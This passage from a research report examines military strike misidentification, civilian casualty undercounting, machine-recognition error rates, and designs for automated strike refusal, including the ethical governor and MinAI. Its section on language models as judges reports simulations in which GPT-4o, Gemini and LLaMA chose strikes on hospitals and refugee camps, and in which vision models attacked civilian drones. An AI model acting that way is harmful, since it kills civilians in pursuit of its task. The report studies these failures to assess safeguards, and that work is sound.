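Misidentification was about four times as common at the visited sites as in the Pentagon's files, probably partly because different errors leave different kinds of evidence. If a man walks into view after launch, a reviewer can spot him in the footage without leaving a desk. To discover a misidentification, someone usually has to find out who the dead were. In more than 1,300 files, Hathaway and Khan found one case in which officials had visited the site and another in which they had interviewed survivors or witnesses. A former senior official told Khan that "you would almost never know" from inside the military that a target had been wrong.

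Khan's sites aren't a random sample either, since reporters could only visit places they could reach and match to a strike. Still, 17% is probably closer to the truth for this war than 4%. It also doesn't contradict CNA's figure of about half for Afghanistan, where much of the fighting took place among villagers, against an enemy without uniforms. In Mosul and Raqqa, aircraft bombed buildings in crowded cities, so one would expect more deaths among families hidden inside or next to real targets.

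The files include several cases in which analysts treated ordinary behaviour as a sign of enemy activity. In September 2015, an air strike on two homes in Mosul killed four civilians. Analysts had decided that Islamic State controlled the property, partly because they saw up to seven men outside, some of whom opened and closed a gate for arriving cars. Nobody saw a weapon, but as with the convoy in Uruzgan, the absence of evidence didn't count in the occupants' favour. According to the later review, this absence would not have seemed unusual, because the group's fighters avoided showing their weapons.

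In another case, from November 2016, the attackers misread the results of their own strike. A task force north of Raqqa saw white bags in a walled compound and thought it had found an explosives factory. It hit a truck leaving the compound, saw what looked like a secondary explosion, and won approval to bomb three buildings because of this. Reviewers later concluded that there had been no secondary explosion. A building near the truck had reflected the blast, and the "factory" was more likely a cotton gin.

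### Where the studies agree

The third major source is *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a review that Congress ordered from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The researchers collected more than 3,000 assessments, investigations and strike records, analysed a random sample and interviewed more than 80 people. Lewis co-wrote the review and CNA collaborated on it, so its agreement with CNA isn't independent confirmation. Khan's visits to the sites come closer to independent confirmation.

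The accounts agree fairly well on causes. Lewis and Ilachinski name transient civilians as one of the leading causes of harm in recent American operations. They point to drone operators' habit of zooming in on the target just before firing, which makes them lose sight of its surroundings. Hathaway and Khan describe the same problem in an attack on a man at a funeral in Mosul, which killed two civilians. Both available aircraft had zoomed in on him, and the reviewer recommended adding another to watch the wider scene. CNA classes swapped vehicles separately, but they would fall under Hathaway and Khan's broader category of misidentification.

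All three mention poor video. Hathaway and Khan found that crews often relied on a few seconds of scanning to decide that no civilians were nearby. McNerney and colleagues report that missions over Iraq and Syria competed for surveillance aircraft.

### Counting the dead from the air

The studies differ much more on how many people died. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 that compared reviews of aerial video with later investigations on the ground. In 19 of 21 cases, the video review missed civilian casualties that the ground investigation found. The sample is small, and commanders presumably sent investigators where they already suspected harm, but chance can hardly explain so many misses.

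Strike footage can't show people under a collapsed roof. It often lasts only seconds or minutes, and may end before rescuers approach, because they may wait for fear of a second strike. Crews film mainly to check whether the weapon worked. When footage was missing, reviewers sometimes closed the case. For example, a strike in al-Bab, Syria, was reported to have killed 12 civilians in February 2017. The reviewer found three strikes in the area but no video or chat logs for any of them, and recommended no further action.

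Reliance on video also skews which incidents the military records. In a 2018 review by the Pentagon's Joint Staff, the military's own sources had identified 168 of 191 credible incidents in the campaign against Islamic State. Yet outside reports accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military is good at noticing small incidents involving people in the open or in vehicles, but worse at noticing deaths inside buildings, where a single strike tends to kill many more people.

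The official figures for 2025 come from three air strikes in Yemen that April, during the American campaign against the Houthi movement. *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (Finley, 2026) reports that a Pentagon review attributed 153 deaths and 243 injuries to the strikes, including 80 deaths at the port of Ras Isa. The Yemen Data Project, which monitors the war, has a higher count for the campaign, according to *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (DeCamp, 2026), an article on an anti-war news site. The earlier figures in this table are from McNerney and colleagues.

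| Place and period | Official count | Independent count |
|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, June to October 2017 | 178 killed, 62 wounded | 774 to 1,600 casualties |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 killed | 490 to 1,118 killed |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 killed | 559 killed |
| Yemen, 2025 | 153 killed, 243 injured | At least 238 killed, 467 injured |

The gap for 2025 is much narrower than the gaps for 2019, possibly because the official total covers three large strikes, the deadliest of which Houthi television filmed in detail. The independent groups don't agree with each other either. Mwatana for Human Rights' *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* counts 213 killed and 363 injured in 46 incidents between December 2023 and May 2025, a lower total over a longer period. Outside groups also lack the military's strike records, so it is harder for them to establish who dropped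 a particular bomb. The true totals are probably above the official ones, but it isn't clear which independent count is closest.

Some of the disagreement is about who counts as a civilian. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2025 total leaves out everyone killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon claims those strikes killed no civilians. After a 2019 strike at Baghuz in Syria, Central Command counted 16 fighters and four civilians among the dead. It did not class another 60 as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms. If an attacker classes everyone aboard a boat as a combatant, its records will show no misidentification, whatever the people were doing there.

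### The missing denominator

The incident files omit some mistaken strikes and do not give the total number of strikes, so they are not enough to calculate how often strikes are mistaken. A cause can account for half of all harmful incidents and still be very rare among all strikes.

Armed forces can calculate something close to the rate of misidentification. Lewis and Ilachinski define the rate of civilian harm as the number of strikes that harm civilians divided by the total number of strikes. CNA monitored such rates every month for the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. In January 2011, its analysts noticed the rates rising for several types of operation. They alerted headquarters, which changed its practices, and the rates fell again. But this measure combines misidentification with collateral harm, and it omits unreported harm. A rate from Afghanistan also would not hold for a naval war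 or a city siege.

Even the total number of strikes is uncertain. McNerney and colleagues found that staff sometimes typed strikes into the log by hand and made mistakes. One operator knew that data were missing but couldn't say how much. When the military replaced a system that stored strike video, an official had to fly to another country to fetch a hard copy of the database. Hathaway and Khan describe strikes on four targets in Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017. The strike database had the correct location for only one of the four.

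The best outside attempt to measure how often air strikes kill civilians is probably *The Uncounted*, a 2017 investigation for *The New York Times Magazine* by Khan and another journalist, Anand Gopal. They tried to find every air strike in three areas of northern Iraq, found about a hundred, and concluded that roughly one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the American-led coalition acknowledged. The one-in-five figure includes collateral deaths as well as misidentifications, and the areas were populated, so it is not the rate of mistaken strikes in general.

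An example with invented totals shows how uncertain the rate is. Suppose an air force carries out 10,000 strikes and acknowledges that 200 harmed civilians. If 4% of those 200 were misidentifications, as in the Pentagon's files, then 8 strikes were mistaken, or 0.08% of the total. Now suppose that investigators on the ground would have found 600 strikes that harmed civilians, and that half were misidentifications, as in CNA's work on Afghanistan. Then 300 strikes were mistaken, or 3% of the total. The second rate is almost forty times the first, and the published evidence doesn't rule out either.

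### Which errors a recogniser could catch

Transient civilians are the most promising case because they are in the open and have just moved into view. CNA proposes an alert for them. But if the operator has zoomed in, software that uses the same picture can't see the surroundings either, so it would need a second camera or a wider view. The alert would also have to come in time to divert the weapon. These incidents make up more than half of the Pentagon's credible cases but only a tenth of the casualties, so a count of incidents exaggerates how many lives such an alert could save. And because the intended target was correct, stopping these strikes wouldn't raise the share of misidentifications the machine catches.

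Recognition software might also catch some cases where a crew is following the wrong vehicle, by comparing it with earlier images of the one they meant to follow. That should work better for a distinctive vehicle, such as a lorry with a torn canopy, than for a common one, such as a white Corolla in Kabul. Errors in which a crew misreads what it sees are also good candidates for software to catch. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, a crew attacked a position after seeing someone drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Reviewers later judged that the object was a small person, probably a child. A classifier could in principle have made the same correction before the strike, if the image was good enough.

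Errors in interpreting behaviour are much harder for software to prevent. At the house in Mosul, the analysts knew there were several men and a gate, but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Perfect software would have reported only the same facts. Old intelligence is a similar problem. One of the "headquarters" in Tabqa became a target because of a single report, almost six months old, that an Islamic State security chief had frequented it. An image of the building couldn't show whether he still did, though software that checked the report's age could have raised a warning.

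Many of the worst incidents involved people or explosives that no ordinary camera could have detected. In March 2017, an air strike on two snipers on a roof in Mosul set off explosives inside the building and killed at least 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors. At Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015, planners expected no civilian deaths from bombing a car-bomb factory, and listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern. The explosions killed as many as 70 people. The military did not know that families displaced by the war were living around the industrial district. A recogniser would not have detected them at night inside the buildings, but planners might have known they were there if they had a record of where displaced people were living.

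In other cases, people saw the civilians and the strike still went ahead. In March 2016, surveillance of a suspected chemical weapons site in Mosul showed ten children playing nearby. Planners classed the children as passing through and decided to bomb at night. One participant in the review objected that the children probably lived in or near the compound. *The New York Times* later visited the site and found that the strike had killed 21 members of a family.

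A year later, planners paused a strike on a house where they thought Islamic State fighters slept, because three children had appeared on the roof. The next day they added the children to the casualty estimate. They also reclassified the house as a weapons workshop, a more valuable target, which allowed the strike to go ahead without higher approval. Khan later found that 12 civilians had died. There was no sign of an Islamic State target at the point of impact, and the fighters' actual sleeping quarters, across the street, were undamaged.

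## What tests of machine recognition show

The number of these errors that software could catch depends on how well it recognises what is in the images that drones and missiles actually collect. Some published test results are excellent, but these tend to come from simple tasks in familiar conditions. There seem to be no published error rates for telling fighters from civilians, the distinction that matters most in law.

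### How an image becomes a score

Most recognisers are neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed in labelled images, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the output matches the labels. Given a new image, a typical classifier calculates one raw number for each class on a fixed list. The softmax formula then converts these into scores that add up to 1. If the raw number for a class is z, its score is eᶻ divided by the sum of eᶻ over all classes. With raw numbers of 2 for "lorry", 1 for "missile launcher" and 0 for "ambulance", the scores are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

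Because the scores must add up to 1, a classifier labels even objects that aren't on its list. Unless the developers add a class for everything else, it will label a combine harvester as whichever listed class the harvester most resembles. A detector goes further than a classifier by searching a larger picture, drawing a box around each object and scoring the box.

Somebody then chooses a threshold, and the software reports only detections that score above it. Precision is the share of detections that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the software detects. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off by averaging precision across the levels of recall. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the real object closely enough. An average precision of 30% is poor, but it doesn't mean that 30%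 of the detections were right.

If a recogniser is well calibrated, about 90 out of 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Without calibration, nobody can choose a sensible threshold for refusing a strike, because the scores don't correspond to a known risk of error.

Recall probably overstates the catch rate, because it is measured on ordinary test images, while the catch rate concerns strikes that people have already got wrong, often because the picture was poor or misleading. Precision depends on how common the object is in the test set, which is another form of the base-rate problem. Overall accuracy counts every error equally, so confusing two models of tank, which makes no difference to a refusal function, lowers the score as much as labelling an ambulance as an army lorry, which is the error the function is meant to prevent.

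### Vehicles and buildings

Vehicles are the easiest targets to recognise, since they have hard outlines and come in a limited number of types. MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the standard test for radar recognition for more than 25 years. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR, and it identified 99.1% of the test images correctly.

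Detectors do much worse on footage that looks more like war. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of unreleased military video. European defence institutes and companies had filmed it in France and Norway, from drones and from the ground, with snow, rain and vehicles half hidden by trees. The best detector approached an average precision of 30%, and all did poorly on small objects seen from the air. These detectors had been trained on civilian images, so the result shows roughly what a force would get from free software. A force that trained its own detectors on military footage should do better, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial.

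Their test was also easier than a refusal function's task because it had only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", with tanks and family cars both counted as vehicles. A detector could have scored perfectly without being able to tell a personnel carrier from a school bus.

In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) is more optimistic about the technology. Shelby Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite and aerial images for the American government. She regards the technology as mature for tracking objects over time and detecting changes in a place, but says that identification good enough for targeting is harder. It can require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and armies keep modifying and disguising their equipment, so a model trained on a fixed set of images soon goes out of date.

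Change detection is the more useful of the two for protected buildings, because it can flag a new wall, like the one at Minab, without having to recognise a school. Recognising one directly is a different task, and published error rates for telling schools or clinics from other buildings from the air are hard to find. (Emblems such as a red cross on a roof are an easier case, and some designs for refusal rely on them.)

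### People in aerial video

A person seen from a drone at normal height may be only a few pixels tall. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports that a detector small enough to be practical on a drone missed 59% of the people (recall 0.410) and that 43% of its detections were false (precision 0.574).

In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) studied drones that search for missing people. A standard detector found 54.5% of the people. They also tried a two-stage arrangement that would suit a strike drone. The aircraft sent its 16 most promising image fragments per frame over a narrow radio link to a larger model on the ground, which scored them again. This raised recall from 44.9% to 53.7%, but the system still missed nearly half the people.

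These figures understate what a detector can do with video, because it examines many frames and needs to find someone only once to raise a warning. If a detector with a recall of 41% had an independent chance in each of five frames, it would find a given person at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.59⁵, or about 93%. The real gain is smaller, because someone who is hard to detect in one frame, such as a person in shadow or in clothes that match the ground, is usually hard to detect in the next. Venkat and Anjali found that both their detectors did very badly on a person who kept still and wore earth tones. Checking more frames also produces more false alarms.

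None of these tests separated children from adults. In Kabul and Uruzgan, the presence of a child should have made the crews hesitate, and a count of people would have added nothing to what they knew.

### Carried weapons

The published results for weapons look much better, mostly because the cameras are closer. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall on 2,191 images that were not used to train its detector. The developers accepted some missed weapons in exchange for fewer false alarms, which makes sense for a security guard who would otherwise get constant alerts. But four out of five test images contained a weapon. On a street where almost nobody is armed, a much larger share of the detections would be false.

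The kind of false detection matters too. The baseline detector in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) labelled a mobile phone and an infrared thermometer as firearms. It was trained on only 400 images, so better detectors surely exist, but drone crews make the same error when they mistake a farmer's tool for a weapon. The detector's average precision on small objects was about 21%, and anything held in the hand looks small from the air.

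Weapon detection might not help a refusal function. A false detection would give the crew another reason to fire. The function would have to treat the absence of a weapon as a reason to object, but if software misses one weapon in ten in surveillance pictures and many more in pictures from a drone, its failure to find one is weak evidence that a person is unarmed. The Islamic State fighters in Mosul also kept their weapons out of sight, so a machine that objected whenever it found no weapon would have refused many lawful strikes on them.

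### Surrender, wounds and status

Almost no error rates have been published for recognising surrender. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* cites a type of South Korean sentry gun as evidence that machines can do this, but it says only that the guns "are claimed" to have the ability, and its sources are two articles from 2015. The claim may well be true, because raised hands are a simple shape and a sentry gun watches a fixed strip of ground at close range. Recognising the same gesture from a drone, in a crowd or in smoke, is a different task, and there seem to be no published measurements of it from 2025 or 2026.

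Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognize. An injured soldier lying in a field looks almost exactly like the motionless figure in earth tones that Venkat and Anjali's detectors missed. Even if software found him, it would have to establish that his wounds left him unable to defend himself, as the law requires, and a picture may not show that.

As for civilian or combatant status, the article says machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, citing a 2016 policy report and a 2020 law article. This ability would be valuable in a war between two uniformed armies, and developers could test it with labelled pictures of uniforms. Testing is harder when fighters wear civilian clothes, because developers can measure an error rate only with images of people whose true status they know. If they take the labels from analysts' past judgements, the software can score well by repeating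 the analysts' mistakes. For example, the men opening a gate at the house in Mosul would have gone into the training data labelled as Islamic State fighters.

Governments nevertheless want the technology to make this distinction. An official quoted by The Cipher Brief described the targeting mission as separating "combatants from non-combatants" and said people are needed to train the machine to do this correctly. Outsiders cannot tell how often the machine gets the distinction right.

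### The military figures are old

Armed forces have released very few numbers about their own systems. Most concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and which now supplies detections to the larger Maven Smart System. The earliest comes from Project Maven's first combat trials, in the Middle East in late 2017. After a week, the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

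In 2024, Bloomberg published the figures that people now quote most often. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times repeated these figures in the present tense in the spring of 2026, when they were two years old. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the conditions that hinder the system, and says accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain. The test results don't show that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024, because the two tests used different images and probably different classes of object. Human analysts got about one object in six wrong, so a machine could help by catching some of their errors if it didn't add too many of its own.

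*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a more worrying result, which the US Air Force disclosed in December 2021. Engineers had trained an experimental program to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an angled view. They then gave it data from a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

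For a refusal function, the gap between 25% accuracy and 90% confidence is worse than the low accuracy itself. If the program had given low confidence scores, they would have triggered a rule such as "refuse if unsure". Ninety percent would have passed almost any threshold a commander was likely to set.

Little public data has replaced these figures. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported that NGA started a pilot scheme in August 2024 to accredit computer-vision models. According to MeriTalk, the criteria cover accuracy, reliability and security, but the scores of accredited models don't appear to be public. A detailed account from the think tank CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, gives many figures for speed but none for errors. It reports that in one series of exercises, about 20 people using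 the system matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Experience in the field may not show how often the software is wrong either, because an armed force can't work that out unless it records which strikes relied on the software. When Airwars asked about a student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024, the military replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped to identify the target.

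### Why accuracy falls outside the test

The Air Force result was not an isolated case, and Shaya's experiments show how a recogniser can score 99% and then fail. The experiments use synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud.

Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, removing the vehicle and leaving a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For each vehicle, the ground looked very similar in the training and test images, so the network could do well by learning the ground. Researchers have known about this shortcut in MSTAR for two decades, and Shaya shows that a newer and larger collection has the same flaw.

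The newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five places. Shaya trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones.

| Part of the image shown | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding the background raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points, so the background had been misleading the network there. But even with the background hidden, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 30.8% on new scenes, where guessing would score 2.5%, so relying on the background explains only a small part of the drop. A larger model first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, scoring 16.8% on the new scenes.

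These numbers exaggerate the problem for a refusal function. Choosing among 40 types of civilian vehicle is much harder than telling a bus from a tank, and a network that mistakes one type of van for another has still recognised a van. But a force that tests its software at home and then fights somewhere else should still expect the software to do worse, and it won't know by how much until it has tested the software where it is fighting.

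A change of viewing angle has a similar effect. When Shaya trained a network on images from a single angle, it correctly identified 83% to 89% of other images from that angle. Across all combinations of training angles, average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding more angles to the training set didn't help when the total number of images stayed the same. Accuracy depended on having training images from close to the test angle. The viewing angle changes by the second as a missile dives at a building, so this is a serious problem for any check that relies on the weapon's own camera.

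Another of Shaya's findings may matter even more for civilians. In one experiment, most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the neglected types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. The network mistook most of the neglected vehicles for types it had seen from that angle. Armies have much more reason to collect pictures of enemy launchers from every direction than to do so for minibuses and ambulances. Shaya did not test whether the effect holds between military and civilian vehicles, but if it does, more training data on enemy equipment could make a recogniser more likely to label a civilian vehicle as military.

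Suitable pictures are scarce in any case. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which tests classifiers on both military vehicles and dog breeds, reports that the internet has fewer images of the vehicles than of the dogs, and that the vehicles' surroundings vary less. A network trained on a small set of images with similar surroundings tends to learn the surroundings.

Part of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from initial test scores that were too high. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so if a developer splits them at random between training and testing, the test partly measures memorisation. When Venkat and Anjali kept whole blocks of recording out of the training data, recall at the same false-alarm target dropped from 32.7% to 12.3%. A buyer comparing two products would need to know how each developer split the data.

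#### When the enemy is trying to fool it

Unlike weather and terrain, an enemy adapts to the software. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate rather than a test result, though a manufacturer has little reason to understate what such systems can do. He thinks they work better in large offensives against targets that aren't hidden.

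Camouflage of this sort mainly hurts software that looks for enemies. Civilians usually want an attacker to recognise them, so they have no reason to hide from software that looks for protected things. Fighters, however, have a strong reason to trigger its veto. Once they learned that American weapons turned away from playgrounds, they could put a swing beside a command post. This would raise the false refusal rate without much affecting the catch rate, at least until crews got used to overriding the machine near playgrounds, including real ones.

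### Language models as judges of targets

Language models with vision aren't limited to a fixed list of classes, as classifiers are. An operator could show one an image and ask whether anything in it suggests a school. In principle, the model could combine clues such as a painted yard, a row of small bicycles and the time of day. Few published tests are relevant to how well such models judge targets, and most of those measure something else.

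*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports the fullest test, which ran 90 simulated crises with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to launching air strikes. The list named the targets, including military ones such as an airbase, dual-use ones such as a power station, and five plainly civilian ones, among them a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value based on the average of three real incidents.

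| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The region where Drinkall set the crisis made no clear difference. Time did seem to matter, since the average casualty value of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A model that behaves well on a single test question might therefore behave worse after two weeks of war.

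The results are disturbing, but even LLaMA chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of its 252 possible moves (six countries taking three actions each for 14 turns). More importantly, the simulation measures what a model chooses when it is playing to win, and it names targets, such as "Civilian Hospital", so the model does not have to identify them. A refusal function would need a model that checks someone else's choice from an image. The three models are also well behind those of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published the same test on newer ones.

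Drinkall describes another 2025 study, by Mavi and colleagues, that comes closer to testing a veto. They gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted how often the models refused. Drinkall objects that war also contains grey zones, and that refusing explicit violations may not be enough. The cases earlier in this report suggest a more basic problem, because hardly any of the orders in them would have looked unlawful on paper. The order for Minab presumably gave the coordinates of a building on a naval base, so a model that refused every order to bomb a school would still have allowed it.

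*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) tested three vision-capable models on defending against incoming drones in simulated games. Each contact had a 70% chance of being hostile, a 15% chance of being a bird and a 15% chance of being a civilian drone shaped like the hostile ones. Across 240 games, the models attacked at most one bird, but each attacked civilian drones dozens of times, in some cases more than a hundred. The models could distinguish objects with different outlines but often failed when the difference lay in small details. A mistaken strike on a white Corolla is much more like attacking a civilian drone than attacking a bird.

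In practice, a language model may judge only the labels produced by vision software, without examining the image. A former technology chief of Maven, cited by CSIS, says these models can take in thousands of detections from such software and find patterns in them. A model used this way would repeat any errors in the labels. It can also make mistakes that people struggle to notice. In an Air Force trial in which AI drafted battle plans, the officer in charge said the errors were subtle, such as failing to account for which sensors suit the weather (Breaking Defense, 2025).

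Developers have said little in public about error rates in military use. In February 2026, however, Anthropic, whose Claude model ran inside the Maven Smart System, said that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that the guardrails such weapons need "don't exist today", according to NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*. The company was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon at the time, but it was also arguing against its own commercial interest. Its statement was about fully autonomous weapons, so it doesn't rule out a system that can only object to a strike.

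### Reliable at what, and for whom

Nathan Wood, who also wrote the article on surrender and distinction, argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) that a weapon's reliability can be stated only for a particular purpose, environment and user. On his view, it is a mistake to treat accuracy figures as properties of the software, as this section has done so far. He gives the example of a rifle that may almost never jam in a laboratory, jam sometimes in a forest and jam often in a sandy desert. Even in the desert, it will work better for a marine who keeps clearing out the sand than for an untrained person.

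Wood then applies this to autonomous weapons. An anti-radar missile that homes in on the strongest signal will hit a civilian transmitter if someone fires it where civilian transmitters are operating. In Wood's view, the missile has worked predictably, and the fault lies with whoever used it there. He concludes that the useful comparison is between people with the system and people without it, rather than between a machine and a person.

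The evidence supports the part of the claim about place. Shaya's network was 96.8% or 22.8% accurate depending on the scene, so neither figure can be taken as its accuracy in general.

A force could still use a veto with a poor average score by switching it on only for tasks where it has tested well, such as checking fixed sites that satellites photograph often. If the right comparison is between crews with the veto and crews without it, the machine could be worse than analysts overall and still be useful, provided that it tends to be right about the targets they get wrong. The Maven figures of 60% and 84% can't settle this, since they don't show whether the software and the analysts failed on the same objects.

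But Wood's argument depends heavily on a competent user who knows the system's limits and allows for them. This works for a rifle, whose user can see the sand. The Air Force program gave no sign that it had exceeded its limits, and its scores suggested that it hadn't. Refusal also poses a difficulty of its own, because a veto is meant to stop a crew that is wrong and doesn't know it. If the same crew decides when the veto is reliable enough to obey, its mistaken belief about the target will influence that decision too. The crew over Kunduz had coordinates that contradicted its view of the hospital, and it stopped relying on them.

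Wood's position therefore fits an alert better than a veto that nobody can override. An alert leaves room for the user's judgement, which he considers part of the system's reliability. A hard veto removes that judgement, so it has to be reliable on its own wherever the next mistaken strike might occur. A force could narrow the problem by having someone other than the crew decide in advance where the veto applies. That person would need test results from each of those places, at the angles and in the weather the crews would face.

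## Designs for automatic refusal and how far they have been tried

Most engineers who have designed refusal systems have tried to keep the recognition task simple. Their software is meant to detect a red cross, a pair of raised hands, or a car that was not there the day before, rather than to tell fighters from civilians. The best-known early design was much more ambitious, and some later ones are partly a reaction to it.

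### What each design checks

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the "ethical governor" in the late 2000s for robots that would select their own targets. One part of the robot, the tactical reasoning engine, proposes an action, and another, the constraint interpreter, compares it with rules written in formal logic. Programmers derive these rules from the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may shoot. The robot may fire only if the action breaks none of the prohibitions and at least one obligation requires it. Arkin's team ran the governor in computer simulations, and no armed force appears to have adopted it.

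Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call the governor the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" machine, one that reasons about everything it is ethically permitted to do. They expect such reasoning to go wrong, especially about proportionality, and worry that a machine that must settle conflicts between competing interests can introduce fatal errors of its own. The governor also depends entirely on the facts it receives, so if the robot has classified a farmer as a fighter, the governor will permit the shot even if its logic is flawless.

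Their alternative is minimally-just AI, or MinAI. People choose the target and order the strike as they do now, but the weapon carries a short list of hard-coded prohibitions. If it detects something on the list in the target area, it does not carry out the order and falls back on a failsafe. The list covers protective symbols, the stored positions of hospitals, schools and religious sites, signs of surrender, and fighters who are out of the fight. The weapon reacts only to protected things whose presence is *unexpected*. If the people who approved the strike already knew about a hospital there, their decision stands.

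The two designs behave differently when they detect nothing. If smoke blinds the sensors on Arkin's robot, it can't confirm that any obligation applies, so it should hold fire. A MinAI weapon would detect nothing protected in the same smoke, so it would continue the attack. This makes MinAI much less disruptive for commanders, but it also means that a weapon with failed sensors will attack as if nothing protected were there, unless the designers add a separate rule for poor visibility.

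CNA's proposal is weaker still, because its four functions only alert the operator or the chain of command. Lewis and Ilachinski chose them from a longer list of measures as promising starting points.

| Design | Inputs | When it objects | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | The robot's own proposed action, its sensor data and coded rules | The action breaks a prohibition, or no obligation calls for it | Hold fire |
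| MinAI | A human order, the weapon's sensor and stored positions of protected sites | An unexpected protected symbol, site or behaviour is in the target area | Attack |
| Transient-civilian alert | Live video of the area around the target | More people appear | Attack |
| Change alert | The images behind the collateral damage estimate, and newer ones | The images differ, for example by extra vehicles near a building | Attack |
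| Swapped-vehicle alert | Earlier and current images of a tracked vehicle | The vehicles don't match | Attack |
| Protected-symbol alert | Live images of the target | A red cross, red crescent or similar sign is visible | Attack |

Two of the alerts fill gaps that Lewis and Ilachinski found in current practice. Armed forces have no standard tool for checking whether a site has changed since the collateral damage estimate, even if weeks have passed. Once a drone crew is following a vehicle, often nobody checks whether it is still the one that analysts identified. Forces in Afghanistan addressed the problem of transient civilians without software by having operators switch to a wider view before deciding to fire.

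Lewis and Ilachinski also suggest an automated pause, in which software would temporarily block an attack if it detected certain risks. They see it as a way to automate what the military calls tactical patience, which means taking extra time to verify a target when the situation allows. Writing in 2022, they saw no armed force seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians.

### Emblems that machines can read

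Any design that relies on detecting protective emblems needs a sensor that can record them. A painted cross relies on colour, which an infrared camera doesn't record. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two British armoured vehicles of the same type. Engineers use one and medics use the other, and only small painted emblems distinguish them.

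Some weapons would not detect an emblem, however clearly painted. The SMArt 155, an artillery round that Hinck and colleagues describe, searches a radius of about 150 metres for targets. It compares each object's shape, material and temperature with those of its intended targets, and attacks without human confirmation if two of the three match. A painted cross changes none of these, so the round would presumably treat an armoured ambulance as a target.

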